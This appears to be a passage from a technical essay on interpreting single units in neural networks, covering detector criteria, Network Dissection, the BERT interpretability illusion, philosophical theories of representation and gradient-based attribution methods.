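| Share of wrong firings at the threshold with maximum informedness | about 99% |
| Sensitivity if only the top 60 count as firings | 0.05 |

By the 75% rule, this unit is a Monarch detector. But at the threshold with the highest informedness, about 99 of every 100 photographs that made it fire showed something else. The unit did not fire on most non-Monarch photographs, since an informedness of 0.82 requires a specificity of at least 0.82, but Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the photographs, so false alarms still far outnumbered correct detections. Raising the threshold so that the unit fires on only its top 60 photographs removes nearly all the false alarms, but it then fires on only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs. Its activation was exactly 0 on 72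 of the Monarch photographs.

The measures differed just as much across whole layers. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers responded more strongly to every member of a class than to every photograph outside it. Another Monarch unit came closest, with 8% of the Monarchs producing higher activations than any other photograph.

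The measures sometimes gave different results even for what a unit responded to most. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers sets of artificial images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and asked whether the images had an object in common. For one channel, everyone saw an object, usually a dog, and the photograph that activated the channel most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". At least 80% of viewers saw a common object for only about 3% to 4% of the units tested in two hidden layers, compared with 59% of the output units.

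The paper concludes that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. It concedes that what counts as a detector is a question of terminology, but suggests, as one reasonable standard, that a detector should produce more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. The unit in the 1% example does not meet this standard at the chosen threshold because it produces 90 hits and 198 false alarms.

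That conclusion covers only the concepts the researchers had labels for. Unit fc6.1199 may well respond reliably to some pattern that is common on Monarchs but has no ImageNet class, and Gale and colleagues say it responds to some unknown feature of this sort. They have good evidence that "Monarch butterfly" is the wrong description, but not that the unit has no accurate description.

### Grandmother cells in a model of tables

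In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical cell that responds to only one thing, such as a particular person's grandmother. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work that found such units in small recurrent networks, including one that responded more strongly to every word containing a certain letter than to any word without it. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for them in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables described emergency patients, and the model predicted outcomes such as a transfer to intensive care. The concepts it tested for were diagnostic codes, and the "neurons" were the 2,304 entries in the output vectors of the model's 12 layers.

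Their measures start from mutual information, which is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the concept:

mutual information = uncertainty about the concept − uncertainty that remains once the activation is known

In the 1% example, knowing whether the unit fired reduces the uncertainty from about 0.081 bits to 0.037, a drop of more than half, even though most of the unit's firings are wrong. The many inputs on which a unit correctly doesn't fire contribute a lot to its mutual information.

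Knauer and Rodner defined a neuron's saliency for a concept by its rank among all the neurons, and its selectivity as that concept's share of the neuron's total:

saliency = −log(share of neurons with at least as much mutual information about the concept)

selectivity = saliency for this concept / sum of the neuron's saliencies for all concepts

A neuron that responded to a single concept would have a selectivity near 1. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron in the last layer and the code for congenital malformations. Its saliency of 6.13 put it among the top five of the 2,304 neurons for that code. The best neuron-code pairs were statistically significant on two of the four prediction tasks, and the researchers concluded that they had not found a grandmother cell.

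Even the best pair calls for some caution. When the code was present, the inputs that best predicted the neuron's activation were past intensive care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, none of which is a congenital malformation. The saliency measure also depends only on rank, so the top-ranked neuron for each concept gets the maximum of 7.74, however weakly it is related to the concept.

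Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) fixed this in their follow-up, *ConceptTracer*, by using mutual information itself, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the saliency. They shuffled the patients' codes to estimate what chance alone would produce. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for any code. Congenital malformations no longer appeared among the best pairs, although the follow-up also used a newer version of TabPFN and left out codes with fewer than 100 cases.

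Selectivity remains hard to compare between studies because it is a share, so its value depends on how many concepts are on the list. A neuron equally related to every concept has a selectivity of 1/24 on a list of 24 broad codes and 1/354 on a list of 354 narrow ones. Like the measures in the AlexNet study, selectivity describes only how activations relate to labels, so it cannot show whether later layers use those activations.

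### The frog's bug detectors

The idea of a single cell as a detector comes largely from work on frogs. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) instead moved discs, squares and other objects in front of frogs while recording from single fibres of the optic nerve. They found four main kinds of fibre. One kind, the convexity detectors, fired when a small dark object with a curved edge entered the fibre's part of the visual field, and kept firing if the object stopped there.

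The researchers worked just as hard to find what did not activate these fibres. Changes in the general lighting had no effect, and neither did the straight edge of a large dark object. When they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, a fibre did not respond, but it responded well to a fly-sized object moving across the photograph. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

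These experiments tested selectivity and found false alarms. For example, a fibre responded well to a dark square slightly wider than its field when the square moved in corner first, but did not respond when it moved in edge first. The frogs lay still throughout, so the experiments could not test use, that is, whether snapping depended on these fibres.

Horace Barlow's 1972 paper *Single units and sensation* turned the idea into a general theory, building on his recordings from frogs in the early 1950s. Barlow proposed that perception depends on a small number of active cells out of a very large population. In his theory, each active cell stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those that words name, and faster firing corresponds to greater certainty that the pattern is present. Weak responses should therefore be less reliable than strong ones. The Monarch unit fits this theory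 better than it fits the idea of a unit as an on-off switch, since its strongest activations were nearly always right.

### Flies or small dark moving things?

A frog will snap at almost any small moving object, and philosophers often use a pellet as the example. Suppose a pellet rolls past and the frog's convexity detector fires. If the cell detects flies, the firing is a mistake. If it detects small dark moving things, the firing is correct. If it detects whatever makes it fire, then it detects "flies or pellets or corners of squares" and its firing can never be a mistake.

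The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren illustrate it with a brain state that is usually caused by dogs but sometimes by a horse in poor light. The problem is to explain why the state represents dogs rather than "dogs or badly lit horses". More recordings cannot settle this, because both descriptions are consistent with every firing and differ only in which firings are errors.

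Fred Dretske argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It gets that function when it comes to control behaviour because it indicates that thing. This makes error possible, since the state can fail to perform its function. But in the ancestors of today's frogs, the frog's cell indicated both flies and small dark moving things, so its function is still ambiguous. Dretske thought that learning could remove the ambiguity, because an animal that learns new signs of flies no longer depends on any one set of visual cues.

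Ruth Millikan looked instead at what uses the signal. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), illustrates her view with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkey that calls produces the signal, the monkeys that respond are its consumers, and the consumers' behaviour fixes what the call means. In the frog, the consumers are the systems that catch and swallow things, and they benefit the frog only if the thing is food. So, roughly, the cell represents food, and firing at a pellet is an error.

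Fodor objected that natural selection cannot settle which description is correct. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was an insect, so selection would have favoured the same cells under either description. Fodor's own proposal was asymmetric dependence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. A state means "dog" and not "horse" if horses cause it only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if horses did not. For the frog, this favours "small dark moving thing", because flies activate the cell only by being small, dark and moving, and a pellet would still activate it if flies did not. The drawback is that the cell's response to a pellet no longer counts as an error.

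Training plays the role of evolution in a neural network, and it leaves the same ambiguity. If every dog in the training photographs has fur and nothing else does, a unit that responds to fur reduces the error as much as one that responds to dogs. An interpreter can still tell the two units apart by showing the network a hairless dog and a fur coat. Which description is better depends on its purpose. "Small dark moving thing" predicts how the frog's cell will respond when a pellet rolls past, whereas "fly" explains why the frog has such a cell and why eating the pellet is a failure. The first kind of description is better for predicting activations on new inputs, but explaining a network's mistakes will probably require the second.

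Theories that rely on history also have difficulty with systems that lack the relevant history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning turning a swamp into an exact duplicate of a person, with no evolutionary past. Network A is a little like this duplicate, since its weights came from a textbook and not from training, yet "both on" describes h2 just as well as it would if the network had been trained. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's less strict view that functions can also come from learning or design.

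### Criteria for language models

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turned this debate into tests. A pattern of activations in a model represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
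- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test whether activations contain information about a property, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations, and check it on new inputs. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, they change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property while their predictions about other properties stay about the same. If the model uses the information, it should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose it has to continue "the man with the children" and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing the information about grammatical number makes this 50% each, the model was using it. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the change has probably disturbed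 something else.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher can correct the model's activations and check whether its output improves. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the suspicion was right.

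Harding describes these tests as an ideal that experiments can only approximate, since nobody can check every other property that a change might disturb. Harding also intends the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. Interpretability researchers have started to use them, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three.

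Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but objects that Harding's criteria apply to only one task at a time. Yetman argues that a representation should help explain behaviour wherever the property matters, as a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. Yetman's own conditions for representation are that a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

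Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wanted correct representation to explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, but accuracy alone explains neither. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about all other streets.

The maps are a good reason not to infer an error in the activations directly from an error in the output, but a weaker reason to stop requiring that error be possible, since both maps could be wrong about the city. For a single unit, the dispute makes little practical difference. Once someone has named a concept and shown that later layers use the unit's firing as a sign of it, any firing that has the same effect when the concept is absent is a mistake. Yetman's complaint about single tasks matters more,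 because a description that holds for only one task doesn't help much in predicting what the unit will do in others.

Harding's criteria apply to patterns of activation, which may involve one unit or thousands. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to neural networks and concludes that neither individual neurons nor sets of neurons generally carry representations. A network may therefore represent and use a concept even if none of its units qualifies as a detector of it.

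## Activation: which inputs make a unit fire

Nobody can run a network on every possible photograph or text, so interpreters run it on a chosen set of inputs, called a probe dataset, and record each unit's activations. The choice of inputs matters even in network A, the small exclusive-or network. Its second hidden unit outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three inputs, so it would seem never to fire if the probe dataset left out (1, 1).

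The full record is usually too long to read. Gerstner and Schütze ran a language model on slightly more than 20 million tokens, which gives 20 million activations for each neuron. Interpreters therefore work from summaries, mostly of four kinds:

- Top examples: the inputs with the highest activations, typically between 10 and 60 of them.
- A range sample: inputs from several bands of activation, including weak ones.
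- The firing rate: the share of inputs on which the activation is above zero, or above some other threshold.
- The activation map: the activation at each position of a picture, or at each token of a text.

The oldest and still the most common choice is to look at a unit's top examples, the inputs that activate it most. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the source of the 75% rule for object detectors, paid annotators looked at each unit's top images and wrote down what they had in common. About 60% of the units in each layer met the 75% rule. This method takes a lot of human labour and uses only a tiny part of the record of a unit's activations.

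### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the annotators with a calculation over the activation maps of every picture in the probe dataset. The calculation scores how well each unit's activation maps pick out the pixels that belong to a given concept.

To get pictures with labelled pixels, the researchers first merged five existing collections into one dataset, Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

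They then ran the network on all the pictures and set a threshold for each unit that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions across all the pictures. Activation maps in deep layers are much coarser than the pictures, so the method enlarges each map to the picture's size and counts every pixel that reaches the threshold as active.

The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union (IoU), added up over the whole dataset:

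IoU = pixels that are both active and labelled / pixels that are active, labelled or both

Suppose that 400 pixels show the concept, the unit is active on 300 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both groups. The union is 400 + 300 − 100 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 100/600, or about 0.17. The unit is labeled with the concept that has the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. This unit's IoU is well above the threshold, although the unit is active on only a quarter of the concept's pixels and two thirds of its active pixels are outside the concept.

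The cut-off is lenient here, since 27 shared pixels would have been enough (27/673 is just over 0.04), and then only 9% of the unit's active pixels would show the concept. The same cut-off is much stricter for common concepts, so "detector" means something different for a colour than for a rare object. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, while a unit is active on only 0.5%. Even a unit that is active only on that colour gets an IoU of about 0.055, and a unit passes 0.04 only if about 74% of its active pixels have the colour.

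In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) counted the concepts matched by units in VGG-16, an image classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used a threshold of 1% instead of 0.5% and kept the cut-off of 0.04. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several units often matched the same concept. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). Unit 150 matched "airplane", although the training labels named only scenes, such as "runway" and "hangar".

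Unit 150's IoU was only 0.09, but a low IoU can understate how well a unit classifies whole pictures. The researchers tested the unit on ImageNet, another photograph collection, using only whether its highest activation anywhere in a picture exceeded 23.4. This separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 85.6%, which is impressive for a unit trained without labels for planes. But the two classes make up only about 0.2% of ImageNet, so if sensitivity and specificity are both 85.6%, about 99% of the unit's firings across ImageNet would be on something else. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet had the same problem.

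Broden also limits the results, because a unit cannot score well if it responds to a pattern that Broden has no label for. In AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters accepted a description written by other people for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For those units, raters found 71% of Network Dissection's labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, the figures were 37% and 82%. The two kinds of label sometimes describe the same pattern at different levels of abstraction. For one unit, Network Dissection's label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines".

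According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit. The network may represent the others only in combinations of units, or not at all.

### What happened when the units were rotated

Almost any mixture of units might match at least one of 1,197 concepts, in which case the individual units would not be special. An earlier study of image networks had concluded that they were not, because it found no difference between single units in high layers and random combinations of them.

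Bau and colleagues tested the idea by rotating a layer. For two units, a rotation could replace the activations a₁ and a₂ with

r₁ = 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂

r₂ = −0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

Each new number mixes both units, but no information is lost, because one can solve the two equations for a₁ and a₂. The researchers likewise applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each rotated unit mixed the whole layer. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

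Later layers could in principle undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated layer is just as useful for classifying scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, by retraining the layers above the rotated one. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

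The experiment is good evidence that training aligned concepts with single units in these networks, and that this alignment is not a by-product of accuracy. It also showed that the older method of looking only at the top image patches can miss differences between units. For some concepts, such as "head", a rotated unit's top patches looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

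### Weak and middling activations

A list of a unit's top-activating inputs can hide how often the unit responds to something else and whether its weaker activations go with different concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether weaker activations go with different concepts. In that paper, neurons are entries in the vectors that a language model's layers pass on, not the MLP neurons of earlier sections. The concepts are the classes of labelled datasets. One dataset consists of news articles in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

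Neuron 1525 of a small Llama model is associated mostly with science and technology articles. Those that activate it about as strongly as the average for that class are about microprocessors and other chips. Those at the upper end of the class's activation range are about subscription plans for Wi-Fi and a phone company listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. At the lower end, one is about a gene that turns animals into marathon runners, and another is about soldiers voting by e-mail. A reader who saw only the top examples would think of "technology companies" and miss that the most typical technology articles are in the middle of the range. This is hard to reconcile with Barlow's theory, in which stronger firing means greater certainty that one particular pattern is present.

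For each class, the activations of a neuron roughly follow a bell curve. Haider and colleagues therefore assign a class the range

average − 2.5 × standard deviation to average + 2.5 × standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the activations spread around their average. To test the ranges, they picked the neurons with the highest activations for one class and tried to make the model fail on that class alone. In one condition they set those neurons to zero on every input. In the other, they set a neuron to zero only when its activation was inside the range for the target class. They did this with half of the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. The table gives the resulting losses of accuracy, in percentage points. DBPedia is a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 classes.

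| Model and dataset | Target class, always zero | Target class, zero in range | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The similar losses for the target class are nearly guaranteed, because the zeroed range includes almost all of that class's activations. The columns for the other classes are more informative. If every class had its own range, zeroing one range would not affect the other classes. That is nearly true of GPT-2 on DBPedia, but the Llama model lost 48 to 66 points on untargeted classes.

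Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between classes as limited, which seems too generous for Llama. Two ranges of equal width are separate only if their averages are more than five standard deviations apart. They also report that the curves overlap more for neurons that respond less strongly to a class, and that in GPT-2 the curves overlap substantially in the early layers and begin to separate only around the fifth or sixth layer. Still, intervening on ranges damaged Llama's general abilities less than intervening on whole neurons. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the range for a news class and to 12.8 with whole neurons. Activation strength clearly carries some information beyond whether a neuron is on or off, even if it does not divide the neuron into several clean detectors.

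### One neuron, three datasets, three meanings

The top examples also depend on which dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model from Google. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer numbers that researchers commonly use as a summary of the sentence, and treated each number as a neuron.

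The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of a song by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash or Tears for Fears. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. A person who had seen only one of these lists would have had no reason to doubt the description it suggested, such as "questions about songs" for the Quora list.

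Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences that activated a neuron most or random picks. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

The researchers then replaced the neurons with random directions (random mixtures of all 768 numbers). Annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top inputs for these directions. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top inputs is therefore no evidence that the neuron means anything in particular, at least in this layer of BERT.

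Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible activations, so a simple classifier could usually tell which dataset a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often neighbours with something in common, whether or not the direction represents anything. Third, people are good at finding patterns. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40 sets.

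The strength of a neuron's top activations also varies between datasets. In one study, a neuron's ten highest activations in each of two datasets had overlapping ranges in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top example from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top example from the other. The strongest activation found in a dataset may therefore be only moderate for that neuron, because the dataset lacks the inputs that activate it most.

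In the rotation experiment, mixing AlexNet's units destroyed most of the detectors, which seems to contradict the result for random directions. Two differences probably explain much of this. Each of AlexNet's units passes through its own nonlinear function, unlike the entries in BERT's final vectors, and this makes training more likely to line up concepts with individual units. Network Dissection also scores a unit on the whole dataset, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately tested lists of ten sentences.

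They did not rule out meaningful directions in BERT. They sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would produce. This kind of pattern shows up in a sample from the whole range of activations but is easy to miss in the ten sentences that activate the neuron most.

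Later studies have addressed this problem by using several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses The Pile, a large mixture of text types, and reports that the top examples for each neuron it examined came from at least two of its component datasets. The paper also argues that its neurons, chosen because they promote one specific next token, are less likely to change meaning. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations came from only one kind of text, and it leaves weaker activations for future work. Language models now write many neuron descriptions from examples of this kind, so those descriptions have the same problem. The section "Testing a claim about what a unit detects" covers how to score them.

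### Positive and negative activations

"The strongest activations" is ambiguous for a gated neuron, whose activation, Swish(g) · u, can have either sign. The gate sum g and the other sum u can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. Here they are for sums of 2 and 3:

| Gate sum g | Other sum u | Swish(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
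| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

When the gate sum is positive, the activation has the same sign as the other sum and can be large. When the gate sum is negative, the activation has the opposite sign to the other sum and is usually small, since Swish never goes below about −0.28. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive sums or two negative ones, and a negative activation can come from either combination of opposite signs.

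The two poles have opposite effects on the residual stream and tend to occur on different inputs. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron whose activation is 2.76 on program code with minus signs and comparisons, and similarly high on formal text about positive and negative polarity. Its activation is −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817" and −3.49 on a phrase about something lasting "for many years". In their analysis, the gate responds to negation and polarity, while the other sum is positive for vocabulary about polarity and negative for the phrases about time. A single description of this neuron would have to be "polarity or duration", which sounds arbitrary. Separate descriptions of the two poles are simpler and also predict the activation's sign.

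Two sets of examples are sometimes too few. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, whose output vector promotes the word "again". One would expect its activations to be positive where "again" is a likely next word. They collected the strongest examples separately for each combination of signs.

When both sums were positive, the examples had no apparent pattern. The strongest was on "door", and the next was on the last part of "volcanoes". When the gate sum was positive and the other sum was negative (67.7% of tokens), the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The neuron lowers the score of "again" in these cases, which may help when a different adverb comes next. The expected pattern appeared only when both sums were negative (about 17% of tokens). The strongest examples in this group were mostly places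 where "again" would fit, such as after "once".

Those activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's highest activation is 3.48 and its lowest is −5.12. A list of top positive examples would have consisted of "door" and "volcanoes", and a list of top negative examples would have shown the adverbs. Neither list would have shown the neuron's clearest function, so separate lists for all four combinations are worth keeping for gated neurons.

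Interpreters have often ignored small negative values, but these also matter in models without gates, many of which use a smoothed ReLU. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studies a small group of neurons that have unusual output distributions and separate similar inputs. Setting only these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero made language models much worse on grammar tests, so the neurons affect the model even when they would be counted as "not firing". Doing the same to many more neurons outside the group left grammar largely intact.

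### Causes and uses that the record leaves out

Even a complete record of a unit's activations, from the lowest to the highest, does not identify which part of the input caused it to fire. Suppose x1 and x2 are either both on or both off in every probe input. A unit that computes max(0, x1) then has the same record as one that computes max(0, x2), although each ignores the input that the other uses. Photographs contain many such pairs. If planes in the probe dataset always appear against open sky, a unit that is active on planes may respond to the wings, the sky, or the edge between them.

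An activation map shows only roughly which part of an image made a unit fire. Each position in a deep layer's map depends on a patch of the image, often a large one, and the map does not show what in that patch mattered. Similarly, a unit's activation at one token in a language model can depend on any earlier token that attention has drawn information from.

A match between a unit's activation and the content of an image does not establish that the image came first. In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied the same scoring to a network that generates pictures of kitchens and found a unit whose activation map matched the lampshades. They point out that this unit cannot be detecting lampshades, because it is active before the picture exists, as part of the computation that draws them.

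We also cannot tell from a unit's activations whether anything later in the network depends on it. If we add a third hidden unit to network A, with the same weights and bias as h2, and the output unit gives it a weight of zero, the new unit fires when both inputs are on, as h2 does, but removing it would not change the output. The two units have equal activations on every possible input, so we cannot distinguish them by their activations, however large the probe dataset is.

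## Gradient: which changes to the input would change a unit

If x1 and x2 are always on or off together, activations cannot distinguish a unit that computes max(0, x1) from one that computes max(0, x2), but a small experiment can. Start from (1, 1), raise x1 a little and leave x2 alone. Only the activation of the unit that depends on x1 goes up. The input gradient collects the results of all such experiments at one input:

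∂a/∂x = (∂a/∂x1, ∂a/∂x2, …)

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the activation a changes as one part of the input changes and the rest stays fixed. At the input (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 0) for one of these units and (0, 1) for the other.

For a unit in the first hidden layer, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by the slope of f at the current pre-activation:

∂a/∂x = f′(z) · w

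For a deeper unit, the chain rule combines the slopes and weights of the layers between the input and the unit, and back-propagation computes the gradient in one backward pass. The gradient of the network's output with respect to a unit is a different quantity, covered in the section "The effect of a unit on later layers".

### Where activation and gradient disagree

The activation is how strongly a unit responds to the current input, while the gradient is how that response would change if the input changed slightly. Either can be large when the other is close to zero.

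| Unit | Input | Activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | (3, 3) | 5 | (1, 1) |
| sigmoid(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| sigmoid(x) | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | (0, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | (3, 3) | 5 | (1, 1) |

The ReLU unit in the table is h2 from network A. At (0, 0) its pre-activation is −1, and a slight increase in either input leaves it below zero. The gradient is therefore zero, although the unit depends on both inputs. At (0, 1) the pre-activation is exactly 0, where the ReLU's slope is undefined and software usually reports 0. Someone looking only at gradients would get zero on three of the task's four inputs.

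At x = 10, the sigmoid unit is almost fully active, but small changes to x barely affect it. This is called saturation. The unit is active only because of x, so the tiny gradient does not mean that x is unimportant. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same problem in whole networks, where important features can get a score of zero.

A purely linear unit has the same gradient at every input, namely its weights, so one gradient describes it completely. For any other unit, a gradient describes only the unit's behaviour near the input where it was computed.

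A gated neuron can also have zero activation and still be sensitive to its input. If the gate sum is 2 and the other sum is 0, the activation is 0, but its gradient with respect to the residual stream is 1.76 times the weights w_in. A small change to the residual stream along w_in would make the activation positive or negative, depending on the direction of the change.

### Adding up gradients along a path

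Saturation is a problem only if one looks at the slope in a single place. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients to avoid this. The method also works for a hidden unit. On the straight line from the reference input x′, or baseline, to the actual input x, the score of the first input is

score of x1 = (x1 − x1′) × average of ∂a/∂x1 along the line

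For h2, the gradient is zero on the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and (1, 1) on the second half, so it averages 0.5 for each input. Each input gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the activation's rise from 0 to 1. For the sigmoid unit, the line from 0 to 10 gives x a score of about 0.5, which is again the activation's full rise.

The result depends on the baseline, which for images is often a black picture. With that baseline, a pixel that is already black always gets a score of zero, even if the unit responds to black dogs.

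The scores also depend on the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that they still add up correctly if another path replaces the straight line. Suppose the path to (1, 1) first raises x1 and then x2. The activation of h2 stays at 0 while x1 rises and goes from 0 to 1 while x2 rises, so x2 gets the whole score. Reversing the order gives it all to x1. Since h2 needs both inputs, there is no fact about which of them deserves the credit, and the choice of path is a convention for assigning it. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies here too, so the scores are a poor guide to what a further change to the input would do.

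Researchers now use gradients in this way for learned dictionary entries as well as single neurons. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), a paper on language models for clinical neuroscience, uses the chain rule to carry scores from sparse autoencoder entries back to the input tokens.

### Choosing examples by relevance

A unit's top examples can include inputs on which its activity made no difference to the network's answer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues proposed instead choosing the inputs on which the unit mattered most to the answer (*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, 2022).

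They measure this with layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for one output class and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × relevance of unit j

If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a later unit's pre-activation of 4, and the later unit has a relevance of 8, the two units get relevances of 6 and 2. A very active unit gets no relevance from a later unit if the weight between them is zero.

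Choosing examples by activation and choosing them by relevance can suggest different descriptions of a channel. In a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The examples with the highest activations suggested "white strokes", while those with the highest relevance suggested white strokes in written characters. One of these channels, 361, also contributed to the classes "whistle", "mop" and "screw", whose photographs contained similar watermarks. But it also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads.

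"White strokes" is therefore the better description for predicting when channel 361 will fire, while "written characters" better describes what the network mostly uses it for. "Small dark moving thing" and "fly" differ in a similar way as descriptions of the frog's cell. Relevance also depends on the output class, so examples chosen by relevance describe the unit together with the layers above it.

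A user study tested the method with two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around its pictures. Participants saw explanations of individual predictions and judged whether the border had influenced them. With relevance maps for single channels and matching examples, participants were right 89% of the time when the border had influenced the prediction and 73% when it had not. With Integrated Gradients maps of the whole prediction, the figures were 54% and 50%, about as good as guessing, yet these participants reported the highest confidence. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because only its explanations included example pictures.

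### Climbing the gradient

The gradient can also serve to build an input instead of explaining one. It gives the direction in which the activation rises fastest, so repeated small steps in that direction should lead to an input that the unit responds to strongly. This is activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) set out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They looked for

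x* = the input of length ρ with the highest activation

where the length of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without a limit of this kind, the search may never end, since the activation of h2 grows for as long as both inputs do.

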